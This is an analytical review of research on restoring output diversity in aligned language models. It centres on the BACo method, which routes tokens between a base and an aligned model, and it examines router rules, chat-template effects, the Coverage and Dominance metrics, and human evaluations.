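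The role of style is also uncertain, because under Nudging the aligned model supplies some of the content too, and a word such as "Yellowstone" narrows the sentences that follow by fixing the topic. Separating the effects of style and content would require inserting stylistic words alone, or comparing them with neutral words at the same positions. The earlier test that forced a mathematics model to begin with "Alright" isolated an opening in this way, but it measured accuracy instead of variety.

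Some narrowing is also desirable. Continuations that never answer the question add to a base model's branching factor, so an opening that makes the model start answering will lower branching even if it keeps every good answer.

### Tokens and meanings

The branching factor counts tokens, so it cannot show whether the lost options were ideas or phrasings. Yang and colleagues give two invented cases. In one, a model has a branching factor of 2 but little variety, because it chooses evenly between two near-synonyms and then continues in almost the same way. In the other, the branching factor is close to 1 because the model picks one token 99% of the time, but otherwise it picks a token that leads to a completely different text. In real outputs, they found no consistent correlation between the branching factor and a standard count of distinct word sequences.

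A case in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows how much entropy can come from wording. The researchers divided a 67,117-character mathematics answer at its line breaks and sampled 16 endings from each break. An entropy rule selected ten branching points, six of them in a late stretch where every ending reached the correct answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested across many prompts whether higher entropy goes with greater differences in meaning between answers. They measured the average dissimilarity of answers with embeddings and fitted a regression that controlled for length, task and model family. When entropy per token rose by one standard deviation, dissimilarity rose by 0.69 on a log-odds scale for base models and by 2.01 for aligned ones. Much of a base model's entropy therefore seems to add little semantic diversity, although embeddings also respond to wording, so a fivefold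 drop in branching need not mean a fivefold loss of ideas. Aligned models were still less diverse than base models at the same average entropy and length.

The distinction matters for any router that separates style from content. If real openings narrow the base model's choice of content, as "Sure" did in the invented travel example, giving the aligned model only the stylistic words still reduces the variety of ideas. If the openings remove only alternative phrasings and irrelevant continuations, little of that variety is lost. Branching measurements alone are consistent with either possibility.

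### Chat templates as openings

Experiments with chat templates measure content more directly. A chat template is the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation belong to the user and which to the assistant. It comes just before the answer, so it works like an opening that the model did not write.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five aligned models the same tasks, once with the full template and once as a plain instruction. When they asked for 1,024 random news items, the plain instruction produced headlines about sports, health, politics and other subjects, while the full template produced headlines overwhelmingly about science. The table shows results for two of the nine tasks. Story scores are average dissimilarities between embeddings, and travel scores are entropies over the places recommended.

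| Model | Stories, template | Stories, plain | Travel, template | Travel, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.19 | 0.38 | 1.31 | 2.50 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 3.87 | 3.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.18 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 3.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.21 | 0.47 | 2.51 | 2.89 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.26 | 0.37 | 1.65 | 3.23 |

The plain instruction gave more variety in 41 of the 45 comparisons across all tasks. The paper's entropy score, as defined, cannot exceed 1, so the travel figures are presumably ordinary entropies. If they use natural logarithms, removing the template raised Qwen2.5's effective number of destinations from about 3 to 29.

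The researchers then removed the template in stages on three of the models. Replacing its special markers with meaningless ones increased variety only a little. Removing the markers but keeping the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped more, but the answers were still much less varied than with the bare instruction. Even minimal conversational formatting seems to narrow the answers. Entropy over the first 50 tokens was also lower with the template. Raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present, and asking for creativity usually did not eliminate the difference.

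Other work has found the same effect. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated the request for a metaphor about time, which had mostly produced rivers and weavers. Without the template, the answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), instruction-tuned models produced less diverse text when prompted in a conversation format than when given plain text to complete, except on one measure for one model. The conversation format also lowered quality.

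The evidence on quality is mixed, however. Yun and colleagues drew up to 32 answers to each of 805 questions and used a reward model to pick the best. Answers with the template won more often than those without it. An unfamiliar format may make an aligned model behave less like an assistant, which would increase both variety and mistakes. To examine this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B with and without the template. The last column shows GSM8K accuracy in percent.

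| Format in training | Format in use | Diversity, WritingPrompts | Diversity, ROCStories | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Template | 0.425 | 0.365 | 39.4 |
| Template | Plain | 0.551 | 0.474 | 23.9 |
| Plain | Plain | 0.526 | 0.398 | 43.6 |

Training and using the model in the plain format kept most of the added variety on WritingPrompts without losing accuracy in mathematics. On ROCStories, it kept less than a third. Some, but not all, of the variety gained by dropping a template therefore comes from the mismatch with training.

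These models had learned in training to associate the template with assistant-style answers. A base model has had no such training, although its pretraining text probably included conversations with assistants. It is therefore uncertain how much an aligned opening narrows the range of ideas in a base model's answers. A direct test would have the base model complete many answers from an aligned opening and many from its own opening, discard the bad answers, and count the distinct ideas left in each group.

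## How BACo lets the base model write at uncertain points

In BACo, the aligned model begins every answer. After that, under BACo's basic rule, the base model chooses the uncertain words. Wang and colleagues pair models of the same size and architecture, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and neither model needs further training.

### The algorithm

Each model reads the prompt in its own format, with a chat template for the aligned model and a plainer one for the base model. The two then build one answer as follows:

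1. The aligned model samples the first token.
2. If the latest token completes a word, the router chooses which model writes next. Otherwise the same model continues the word.
3. The chosen model samples the next token from its own distribution.
4. If it draws the token that ends the text, the software checks whether the aligned model also ranks that token first. If not, the chosen model draws again with the end token excluded.
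5. The answer stops at an accepted end token or at a maximum length. Until then, the process returns to step 2.

The first-token rule exists because early choices strongly influence the rest of the text, and the two models disagree most at the start. Wang and colleagues found that starting with the aligned model makes a broken answer less likely. The rule covers only one token, so the base model can start writing at the second.

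BACo switches models only between words, which prevents malformed words where the two models split text into different tokens, particularly around punctuation and rare words. A formatting element made of several tokens also has to come from one model.

After a handoff, a model has to continue from text it would not have written. An aligned model may then stop too soon, and a base model may repeat itself or produce a long list. The rule about endings deals with this situation by requiring the aligned model's agreement before an answer ends. This keeps the base model from ending an answer early and keeps either model from ending it through an unlucky draw. But the rule can only block an ending, not force one, so if the aligned model's first choice is to stop and the router picks the base model, the base model can carry on writing.

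Excluding the end token also raises the probability of every other token. If a base model gives the end token a probability of 0.9 and ten other tokens 0.01 each, each of the ten rises to 0.1. The uncertainty rule limits this increase at low thresholds. With γ = 0.4, the base model writes only where no token reaches 0.4, so the exclusion multiplies the other probabilities by at most 1.67.

Each token can require a forward pass through both models. On one A100 graphics processor, the prototype generated 19.2 tokens per second, compared with 40.0 for the aligned model alone.

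### The routers

Wang and colleagues define ten single rules. In each case, the aligned model writes if the condition does not hold.

| Router | The base model writes when |
|---|---|
| -P | its own top-1 probability is below γ |
| -H | its own entropy is above γ |
| -P-A | the aligned model's top-1 probability is below γ |
| -H-A | the aligned model's entropy is above γ |
| -PR | its top-1 probability divided by the aligned model's is below γ |
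| -HR | its entropy divided by the aligned model's is above γ |
| -FC | both models sample a content word |
| -PUNC | neither model's next token is punctuation or formatting |
| -RAND | a random draw with probability γ selects it |
| -JUDGE | another language model approves |

-P is the reverse of Nudging, so even at the same threshold, the base model writes most of the tokens under Nudging but only a small share under -P. With γ = 0.5, on the mathematics answers that Fei and colleagues examined, it would write about 89% of the tokens under Nudging and about 11% under -P.

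-H uses the whole distribution instead of only the highest probability, as -P does. Suppose the base model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each at one position, and at another gives one token 0.5 and fifty others 0.01 each. -P treats both positions the same because the highest probability is 0.5 at each. The entropy is 0.69 at the first and 2.65 at the second, so -H with a threshold of 1 would let the base model write only at the second. Whether that is better depends on whether the fifty tokens are reasonable options, such as names for a character, or mostly mistakes.

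Applying the same tests to the aligned model works less well because its confidence varies less across positions. In the invented travel answer with four destinations, the aligned model gives Yellowstone a probability of 0.97, so -P-A would let the aligned model choose the destination unless γ were above 0.97.

-PR and -HR come closest to measuring how much alignment has narrowed a choice. For the same destination, the base model's top-1 probability is 0.40 and the ratio is 0.41, so under -PR with γ = 0.5 the base model would write the word. If each model gives two synonyms a probability of 0.5, the ratio is 1 and the aligned model writes the word, which loses no diversity because its choice is as varied as the base model's. But a low ratio may also mean that training made the aligned model more certain for a good reason, such as having learned the correct next step of a calculation.

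-HR has a further problem when both entropies are very small. If the base model gives a token probability 0.99 and the aligned model gives it 0.999, with one alternative in each case, the entropy ratio is about 7. The ratio for the travel destination is nearly 8, so -HR would treat a word that hardly varies in either model much like an open choice among four places.

Of these rules, -FC comes closest to handing off only style, because it aims to leave function words to the aligned model. It has no uncertainty test, so the base model also writes names and facts on which it may be confidently wrong. -PUNC follows the same idea with a simpler check that needs no software to identify parts of speech. Wang and colleagues found the two performed about equally well, and used -PUNC in some experiments to save computation.

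In the published pseudocode for -FC, the chosen model draws a token after the router has decided. Suppose that at some position the base model samples a content word 60% of the time and the aligned model does so 90% of the time. The router then picks the base model 54% of the time. If the base model draws again, 40% of those draws will be function words, so it will write a function word about 22% of the time overall, despite the rule. Keeping the word it had already proposed would avoid this.

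-RAND and -JUDGE are controls. -RAND shows what mixing the models achieves without choosing the positions. In -JUDGE, a separate aligned model decides whether the text could continue in different ways at this point and whether the base model's proposed word is acceptable. The judge is told to assess whether the context makes the next word predictable with high confidence, so it estimates from the text what -P gets directly from the base model's probabilities.

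### Combining uncertainty with word type

A combined router applies several rules in order. Each rule selects the base model, selects the aligned model or defers to the next rule, except the last, which must select a model. The rules run in the reverse of their order in the router's name, so -P-PUNC checks for punctuation before it checks uncertainty. The main text of the paper likewise describes -P-FC as a function-word check with -P as the fallback. Under this reading, the aligned model writes all function words, and the base model writes content words only where it is uncertain.

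The appendix describes the combinations differently. In its version of -P-PUNC, the base model writes the word if its sampled token is not punctuation or formatting, or if its top-1 probability is below γ. The table compares the two versions when both models propose the same kind of token.

| Next token | Base model's top-1 probability | Punctuation check, then -P | "Any one of" the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
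| Word | Below γ | Base | Base |
| Word | γ or above | Aligned | Base |
| Punctuation | Below γ | Aligned | Base |
| Punctuation | γ or above | Aligned | Aligned |

The second row matters most because it covers every ordinary word that the base model is confident about. Under the appendix wording, the base model writes these words too, and the aligned model contributes only some of the punctuation. Changing γ would therefore affect which model writes a comma, but not which model writes an ordinary word such as a destination. Under the appendix wording for -P-FC, the base model writes every function word it samples, which is even stranger because -FC is meant to give function words to the aligned model.

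The pseudocode is consistent with both versions. A punctuation check that chooses the aligned model for punctuation and otherwise passes produces the third column, while one that chooses the base model for words and otherwise passes produces the fourth. The rest of the paper fits the third column better. Wang and colleagues present the threshold as a single control for trading quality against diversity, which would hardly work if the base model wrote nearly every word at every setting. For their human evaluation, they also tuned -P-PUNC to almost the same reward score as the aligned model, which would be surprising if an 8-billion-parameter base model had written almost all the text. This evidence is indirect, but the router in the released code, in the first author's GitHub repository YichenZW/base-align-collab, should show which version produced the published results.

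The paper defines the -PUNC rule in two ways. In the main text, the aligned model takes over when its top-ranked token is punctuation, while in the appendix it takes over when either model's top-ranked token is punctuation. If the base model's top-ranked token is a full stop and the aligned model's is a word that continues the sentence, only the appendix version stops the base model from writing the full stop.

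### One story at six thresholds

Wang and colleagues illustrate the threshold γ with a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. They used the -P router and greedy decoding, so the differences between answers come from γ, not chance. Every answer starts by announcing the story. The sentence counts below exclude this announcement, but the token counts include it.

| γ | How the story starts | How it ends | Sentences | Tokens |
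|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (base only) | A girl named Mary has a dog named Spot | They play with a ball in the park | 4 | 46 |
| 0.9 | The same, but Spot is "very friendly" | They go to the park | 3 | 45 |
| 0.6 | The same as at 0.9 | They see a boy playing with a ball | 4 | 59 |
| 0.3 | The sun sets as Lily walks her dog Max | Lily joins a man who is playing with a ball | 5 | 85 |
| 0.1 | The sun sets over the town of Dogwood | Sarah hugs Max, whom she rescued as a puppy | 5 | 150 |
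| 0.0 (aligned only) | Shy, gentle Lily loves her dog Max | They walk home after finding a hidden clearing | 5 | 146 |

As γ falls, the aligned model writes more of the text, and the story becomes longer and more detailed. Only the three lowest settings produce five sentences of story. The story changes unevenly, since lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.6 keeps Mary and Spot, but lowering it to the next setting, 0.3, replaces the characters and the opening scene.

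Because decoding was greedy, the first difference between two answers shows which model wrote a word and roughly what top-1 probability the base model had there. At γ = 0.0 and γ = 0.1, the answers appear identical until the first word of the story, which is "Lily" at 0.0 and "The" at 0.1. The base model must therefore have supplied "The", with a top-1 probability below 0.1. That word changed the opening from a description of a girl to one of a sunset. Because "The" is a function word, the -FC rule, which protects style, would have kept the aligned model's choice, "Lily", and blocked this change of content.

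Two other differences involve punctuation. The announcement ends with a full stop at γ = 0.6 and a colon at γ = 0.3, so the base model's confidence in the full stop was between 0.3 and 0.6. After "The sun was setting", the base model ends the sentence at γ = 0.3, but at γ = 0.1 the aligned model writes "over" and the sentence goes on to describe the town. The base model's confidence in that full stop was therefore between 0.1 and 0.3. Some base-heavy text may be short because of full stops rather than a lack of ideas, in which case a punctuation rule would be useful in practice.

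The example gives only one answer per setting, so it shows how γ changes an answer but not how varied the answers are. The base model's own story is the plainest of the six, and its variety appears only when it samples.

### Answers that stop too soon

BACo's answers are more likely to end early when the base model writes more of the text. The stories at γ = 0.6 and 0.9 are mild cases. In a clearer case, Wang and colleagues sampled ten jokes with the -P router, and one answer consisted only of "Here's one for ya." The router switched models after that sentence. The new model could not continue sensibly from the informal opening and likely gave the end token a high probability.

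The rule about endings cannot prevent this because it accepts the end token when the aligned model ranks it first, and an unfamiliar opening can cause that ranking. The problem affects the unusual openings that a diversity method is meant to keep. But stopping can be best when a text has started to loop or turn into nonsense, as often happens at high temperatures.

Wang and colleagues suggest detecting these answers by their length and sampling again. This would repair individual answers but also remove some variety. Suppose 20% of answers start in an unusual way and half of those stop early, while ordinary answers never do. Once every failed answer was replaced, only 11% would start in an unusual way. Keeping the joke's opening and drawing a different next word would preserve more of the unusual starts, although the continuation might still be poor.

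### Where the base model writes

With -P-PUNC, the base model's share of the words and the frequency of switches between the models are both highest near the start of an answer and decline later. Wang and colleagues found this on all three of their datasets, which contain short open-ended requests, real chatbot conversations and film synopses to continue. They suggest that the models become more confident as they have more text to build on. The appendix version of the router would be less likely to produce this decline, because it also gives confident words to the base model.

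Part of the decline may come from some answers ending early. The researchers measured the base model's share at each token position across all the answers, so the later positions include only the longer answers. If answers with many base-model words tend to be short, the later averages come mostly from answers in which the aligned model was already writing more. The base model's average share would then fall even if it stayed constant within every answer. Comparing only answers of similar length would show whether the share also falls within answers.

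Having more base-model words near the start suits stories, because many choices of character and conflict are possible in the opening, while the ending has to agree with what came before. This pattern also fits the resampling result that late branches change less of an answer's substance. In a list, however, the fifth suggested destination can be as open a choice as the first. If the base model has become more confident by then, a fixed threshold gives the later items to the aligned model, so the answers may differ at the top of the list and become more alike further down.

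Wang and colleagues propose thresholds that change with position as future work. For -P, γ would have to rise through a list to keep the base model involved. The base model would then also write more words where only one choice fits, such as the second half of a place name, unless γ rose only at the start of each item. The routers in their main experiments look only one token ahead. A router that compared several words or a whole sentence from each model could more easily detect whether a new item was starting and whether the two models would suggest different places.

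## Automatic and human tests of BACo's diversity

Wang and colleagues tested BACo by drawing ten answers to each prompt and scoring each set for variety and quality. They ran most experiments with Llama-3-8B and its Instruct version, and repeated some with Olmo2-7B and its Instruct version.

The prompts came from three datasets. The NoveltyBench prompts include requests for a die roll, an African capital, a poem or a recommendation, and the WildChat prompts are open-ended requests like those in the pilot. In Narrative-Discourse, the model reads a film synopsis up to the first major turning point and finishes the story.

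### Eleven measures of diversity and two of quality

The lexical measures compare wording. Distinct-n, for example, divides the number of different n-word sequences in the ten answers by the total number of n-word sequences. The semantic measures include dissimilarity between embeddings, the number of clusters found by *NoveltyBench*'s classifier, and semantic entropy. Another is the Vendi score, an effective number of different answers that ranges from 1 when all ten are identical to 10 when all are completely dissimilar.

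The two quality measures are the score from a reward model and the text's perplexity under the aligned model, which is the exponential of the average surprise per token. Lower perplexity counts as better, so text scores well when the aligned model would have been likely to write it, and an unexpected idea lowers the score even when a reader would welcome it.

Pairing each diversity measure with each quality measure gives 22 combinations. Coverage and Dominance summarise a method's results across all of them.

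### How Coverage and Dominance work

Most of the methods have a setting that trades quality against diversity. For a single model it is the temperature T, and for Nudging and BACo it is usually the threshold γ. Changing the setting traces a curve of quality against diversity, and the researchers rescale both axes. On the quality axis, 0 is the base model's score at T = 1 and 1 is the aligned model's. On the diversity axis, 0 is the aligned model's score at T = 1 and 1 is the highest score the measure allows. They discard any point outside the range 0 to 1 on either axis.

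Coverage is the area under the curve, so it lies between 0 and 1. Dominance is one method's share of the best trade-offs across all methods. The table shows two invented methods, whose curves are straight lines between the points.

| Rescaled quality | Diversity, method A | Diversity, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |

Method A has a Coverage of 0.50 and method B has 0.29. The curves cross at a quality of 0.75, so along the quality axis A accounts for 75% of the best trade-offs and B for 25%. Wang and colleagues also calculate the share along the diversity axis and take the harmonic mean of the two shares.

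Method B is still the better choice for someone who wants answers almost as good as the aligned model's. Above a quality of 0.8, the area under its curve is 0.05, compared with 0.024 for A. Coverage gives variety the same weight at the base model's level of quality as at the aligned model's, although few people would use answers of the base model's quality.

### Results across the three datasets

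The table gives averages for the Llama pair over all three datasets.

| Method | Lexical Coverage | Semantic Coverage | Overall Coverage | Lexical Dominance | Semantic Dominance | Overall Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 12.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% |
| Aligned model | 0.269 | 0.104 | 0.186 | 49.0% | 29.2% | 39.0% |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 | 0.261 | 9.3% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
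| BACo, best result | 0.445 | 0.360 | 0.403 | 24.9% | 40.5% | 32.7% |

BACo had the highest Coverage on both lexical and semantic measures. The aligned model's semantic Coverage was well under half its lexical Coverage, which fits the earlier evidence that raising the temperature changes words more than ideas.

The aligned model, however, came first on overall Dominance, with 39.0% to BACo's 32.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute its lead on the lexical measures to high temperatures, which produce long, low-quality texts full of unusual words. BACo led on the semantic measures, but the aligned model alone supplied 29.2% of the best trade-offs.

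The base model's Coverage looks odd because it is the same to three decimal places on the lexical and semantic measures, both here and on *NoveltyBench* alone, where it is 0.142. Such different measures are unlikely to agree that closely, so the number probably depends more on how the calculation closes the curve at the edges of the square than on how diverse the base model's outputs are.

BACo's lead over Nudging comes mainly from *NoveltyBench*, where BACo scored 0.474 and Nudging 0.176. If the three datasets count equally in the averages, BACo averaged about 0.37 on the other two and Nudging about 0.30.

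The abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper reports a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality, and the introduction gives 19.0% for random switching. Both figures match differences in Coverage, since 0.474 − 0.261 = 0.213 and 0.451 − 0.261 = 0.190. But 0.474 and 0.451 are the scores of the best router and the random router on *NoveltyBench* alone, while 0.261 is Nudging's average over all three datasets. If the percentages come from these subtractions, they compare results on different prompts, and they are differences on a scale from 0 to 1, not percentage increases. When both scores cover the same datasets, BACo's lead over the best competing method is 0.142 across all three and 0.274 on *NoveltyBench*. The 32.7% for Dominance is a share of the best trade-offs and cannot be compared with these differences in Coverage.

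The researchers also tested prompting, a modified beam search, and two ways of pooling the models. None reached 3% overall Dominance. One prompting method asks for a different answer each time within one conversation. It had roughly matched human variety in earlier tests on leading models, but here it supplied only 1.1% of the best trade-offs on *NoveltyBench*. These methods have no Coverage scores, presumably because they have no comparable parameter to vary. A method run at a single setting can supply only a small part of the frontier, so a low Dominance score doesn't mean it works badly at that setting.

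BACo was faster than the prompting methods. It took 22.9 seconds per answer on one graphics processor, compared with 90.5 for repeated prompting in one conversation and 9.8 for the aligned model alone. Holding both models in memory took 29.2 gibibytes, compared with 15.1 for one.

### Nudging against BACo's uncertainty rule

The *NoveltyBench* results allow a comparison of the two opposite rules for uncertain words. The table lists Coverage for the Llama pair.

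| Method | Lexical | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 0.192 | 0.161 | 0.176 |
| Aligned model | 0.273 | 0.128 | 0.200 |
| -JUDGE | 0.302 | 0.254 | 0.278 |
| -FC | 0.419 | 0.382 | 0.401 |
| -P | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.415 |
| -P-FC | 0.435 | 0.406 | 0.421 |
| -H-PUNC | 0.466 | 0.427 | 0.446 |
| -RAND | 0.493 | 0.409 | 0.451 |
| -P-PUNC | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.474 |

With -P, which lets the base model write where it is uncertain, semantic Coverage was about two and a half times as high as with Nudging. This matches what the invented travel example would lead us to expect from a base model that stays uncertain about the destination after an aligned opening. Nudging was slightly more diverse than the aligned model on semantic measures but less diverse on lexical ones, as expected if the aligned model chose most of the phrasing.

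The two methods also differ in how they begin, end and repair an answer, so the choice of model at uncertain words may not explain the whole gap. And since random switching beat both, the gap may be due more to Nudging's rule hurting variety than to -P's rule helping it.

The content-word rule, -FC, uses word type without any uncertainty test, and it reached a semantic Coverage of 0.382, three times the aligned model's. Separating style from content can therefore restore variety in meaning, even with crude word categories. But -FC did no better than choosing words at random.

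### How well random switching did

Only one router, -P-PUNC, had higher overall Coverage than the random router. The random router's gain over the aligned model was 92% of the best router's gain overall and 87% on semantic measures.

The travel question with eight destinations shows how this can happen. If each word has a 0.3 probability of coming from the base model, Yellowstone's probability falls from 0.93 to 0.69, and ten answers name 3.6 different places on average, compared with 1.7 for the aligned model alone and 5.9 for the base model alone. Random routing works without identifying the important word because any word may come from the base model. The drawback is that the base model also writes 30% of the words where variety isn't useful.

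Wang and colleagues argue that random switching is competitive only superficially. On semantic entropy it supplied none of the best trade-offs (zero Dominance), and -P did modestly but consistently better on embedding dissimilarity, the Vendi score and semantic entropy. The semantic entropy result is a good reason to doubt the random router, but zero Dominance means only that some other method was always better, perhaps only slightly. Random switching still had higher average semantic Coverage than -P, so it must have done better on at least one other semantic measure. Among the routers alone, it also supplied 17.0% of the semantic frontier, compared with 8.5% for -P and 4.7% for -FC. These averages do not support the claim that random switching's gains are limited to wording.

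The choice of where to switch seems to affect semantic diversity somewhat. -P-PUNC beat random switching by 0.043 on semantic Coverage but by only 0.002 on lexical Coverage. However, the researchers chose -P-PUNC as the best of seven routers on the same prompts, which slightly favours it.

Counting all seven routers together affects Dominance more. On *NoveltyBench*, the seven routers supplied 47.9% of the best trade-offs, including 14.3% from -P-PUNC, and the aligned model supplied 26.1%. When -P-PUNC was the only BACo router compared, it supplied 50.9% and the aligned model supplied 31.8%. The second comparison is fairer, because including several routers splits the share among them.

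### The rules that every router shares

Every BACo router, including the random one, follows the same rules about the first token, word boundaries and endings. These rules could partly explain why random switching succeeds.

One competing method provides an indirect test of the shared rules. It merges the two models' next-token distributions at every step and samples from the result. If it averages the probabilities equally, it is equivalent to the random router at γ = 0.5 without the shared rules. It supplied 0.0% of the best trade-offs on *NoveltyBench*, while the random router supplied 9.5%, which suggests the shared rules help a good deal. However, the random router could also vary γ, and the equivalence doesn't hold if the merging method averages log-probabilities instead. Running the random router with each rule removed in turn would be a much clearer test.

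The shared rules are not enough to create variety without a base model. Wang and colleagues used -P-PUNC to combine two aligned models, from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, with the more varied one replacing the base model. The pair's coverage was 0.014, and 0.006 on semantic measures.

This control is less decisive than it looks from the numbers. -P-PUNC hands a word to the other model only when the model in the base role is uncertain, and aligned models seldom are, so there may have been few handoffs. The scale also sets an aligned model's diversity at T = 1 to zero, so a pair of similar aligned models can gain little area. Random switching between the same two models would show whether the failure came from the models or from the router.

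### Olmo2 and questions with checkable answers

With the Olmo2 pair, Nudging had higher Coverage than BACo on *NoveltyBench*.

| Method | Overall Coverage | Overall Dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.098 | 11.7% |
| Aligned model | 0.209 | 30.5% |
| Nudging | 0.281 | 5.5% |
| BACo (-P-PUNC) | 0.236 | 44.0% |

BACo was only slightly ahead of the aligned model, although it had the largest share of the best trade-offs. Nudging probably had a reasonable curve over a wide range of quality but was seldom the best option at any point. So the ranking of the two opposite rules on Coverage depends on the models. One possible reason is that an aligned opening makes the Olmo2 base model more confident about content words. In the travel example, that was enough to put Nudging ahead of BACo's uncertainty rule, but nobody has tested whether this happens with Olmo2.

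Wang and colleagues also compared -P-PUNC with the aligned model at different temperatures on GSM8K and on IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check. BACo had the better trade-off on both. In this comparison, the aligned model can gain diversity only by running at a higher temperature, which also lowers its accuracy, so BACo can have the better trade-off and still be less accurate than the aligned model at an ordinary setting. Some loss of accuracy is likely, because in the token-swapping experiments, replacing 5% to 10% of a reasoning model's tokens with the base model's erased the gains from its training.

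### One prompt from each kind of task

In some of BACo's printed answers, the two models appear to divide the work much as they do in the travel example. For the *NoveltyBench* prompt "Name one reputed job", the aligned model named a data scientist seven times and a pilot three times. Nearly all of BACo's answers open with "One reputed job is", but the first ten name eight different jobs, including a policeman, a teacher and a cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. Two of BACo's answers are broken, including one that follows this opening with "Click here for more information".

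The scores printed with this example exaggerate the difference between BACo and the aligned model. The paper lists about 20 answers for BACo but ten for the aligned model, and a larger group can contain more meanings. BACo's semantic entropy is 2.60, while the maximum for ten answers is ln 10, or about 2.30.

The measures can miss differences between long stories that are obvious to a reader. One prompt is the opening of *Quasi*, about a hunchbacked torturer in medieval France who wins a meeting with the Pope. The paper prints three stories from each model, chosen at random from ten. In all three from the aligned model, the hero's jealous friend Duchamp schemes against him and King Guy loses his throne. In BACo's stories, the hero becomes Pope in one and a celebrated chef in another, and the third ends with Duchamp taking back his job as a torturer. Yet semantic entropy was 2.06 for the aligned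 model and 2.10 for BACo. Long stories rarely imply one another, so the score is close to its maximum even when their plots are similar.

### Diversity in long stories

On the long stories, the base and aligned models both had higher semantic Dominance than BACo. Wang and colleagues think the standard measures distinguish long texts poorly because a single embedding of a whole story loses the order of events, so they added two measures of structure.

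The first measure records how far through each story five turning points come. The distance between two stories is the average difference in these positions. If one story has its turning points at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and another has each of them 10 percentage points later, the distance is 0.10. The second measure has a language model rate the story's emotional intensity at regular intervals, fits a curve to the ratings, and compares the curves with KL divergence.

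At a similar perplexity, BACo's stories varied markedly more than the aligned model's on both measures. But these measures compare the stories' pacing rather than their plots. A story about a new Pope and one about a chef would have a distance of zero if their turning points came at the same places. Two stories with the same plot would count as different if one had a longer introduction. Some of BACo's gain may come from passages where the base model's text strays from the story.

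A later test on the same dataset was less favourable to BACo. Sahu and colleagues compared their own single-model method with BACo, which used the -P-PUNC router. They added a measure that comes closer to comparing plots. GPT-5 mini reduces each story to a graph of characters, places and events in order, with the names removed, and estimates how many changes would turn one graph into another. The table shows two of their six main measures and the number of the six on which BACo scored as more diverse than the aligned model.

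| Models | Vendi score, aligned to BACo | Graph distance, aligned to BACo | Measures favouring BACo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.91 to 3.50 | 0.366 to 0.374 | 2 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.68 to 3.20 | 0.442 to 0.476 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.36 to 2.57 | 0.416 to 0.370 | 3 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.26 to 2.97 | 0.453 to 0.395 | 2 of 6 |

BACo was more diverse in 11 of the 24 comparisons, about what chance would produce. With Llama, about 18% of the names of characters, places and so on were unique among stories for the same prompt, whether or not BACo was used. Quality changed little. BACo's stories were a little less coherent for three of the four model pairs, but a reward model for good writing scored them higher for all three Qwen pairs.

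Each pair has only one BACo result, so another threshold might have produced more variety, and Sahu and colleagues had less reason to tune BACo than their own method. Still, the result counts against BACo as a ready-made way to make stories more varied, because anyone who uses it also has to choose a threshold.

### What human judges compared

Four computer science students rated answers from BACo and the aligned Llama model on *NoveltyBench* and WildChat. Wang and colleagues took 20 prompts from each dataset, favouring those with shorter answers, and used three answers per prompt from each method. The students scored each answer from 1 to 5 for quality. They then compared the two sets of three answers for diversity overall, in format and in content, and picked the most creative of the six.

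| Judgement | *NoveltyBench*, aligned | *NoveltyBench*, BACo | WildChat, aligned | WildChat, BACo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 4.04 | 3.44 | 3.83 |
| Overall diversity, wins | 21.0% | 79.0% | 36.1% | 63.9% |
| Format diversity, wins | 25.4% | 74.6% | 26.8% | 73.2% |
| Content diversity, wins | 22.9% | 77.1% | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| Most creative answer | 20.4% | 79.6% | 38.2% | 61.8% |

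The judges preferred BACo on every question, but the researchers had first adjusted both systems until their automatic quality scores were nearly equal, at 5.93 for the aligned model and 5.85 for BACo. In the pilot on WildChat, the aligned model had scored 7.62 at its default setting. If the scores are on the same scale, matching the two systems made the aligned model considerably worse than it is in normal use.

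In the printed example, a 74-year-old woman in Corfu wants an email inviting her boyfriend to visit, and the aligned model answers at a temperature of 1.45. Its emails start fluently and then slip into nonsense, such as a walk along "the cobblestone streets of Chand bundles". The quality ratings therefore do not show that BACo writes better than an ordinary assistant, since the aligned model would probably have scored well above 2.83 at T = 1.

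The gibberish also affects the diversity votes. Judges were instructed to choose the other group if one contained too much gibberish for them to assess its diversity. A group of aligned answers with varied ideas could therefore lose on diversity because it was badly written. The paper does not report how many votes were decided this way. The creativity votes have a similar problem, since few judges would pick a garbled answer as the most creative.

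Matching on automatic quality is still a reasonable way to compare two methods of adding variety, and BACo did better in that comparison. The judges agreed closely about quality, with a correlation of 0.82, and they saw a clear difference where the automatic scores showed none. The reward model evidently overrates aligned text at high temperatures. If it does so throughout the automatic tests, they understate BACo's advantage over raising the temperature.

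That advantage varies by dataset. The 42.8% increase in human ratings that Wang and colleagues report for BACo comes from NoveltyBench, while the increase on WildChat was 11%. The content votes also weakened on WildChat's more realistic requests, while the format votes stayed about the same, so the judges saw more variety in presentation than in ideas.

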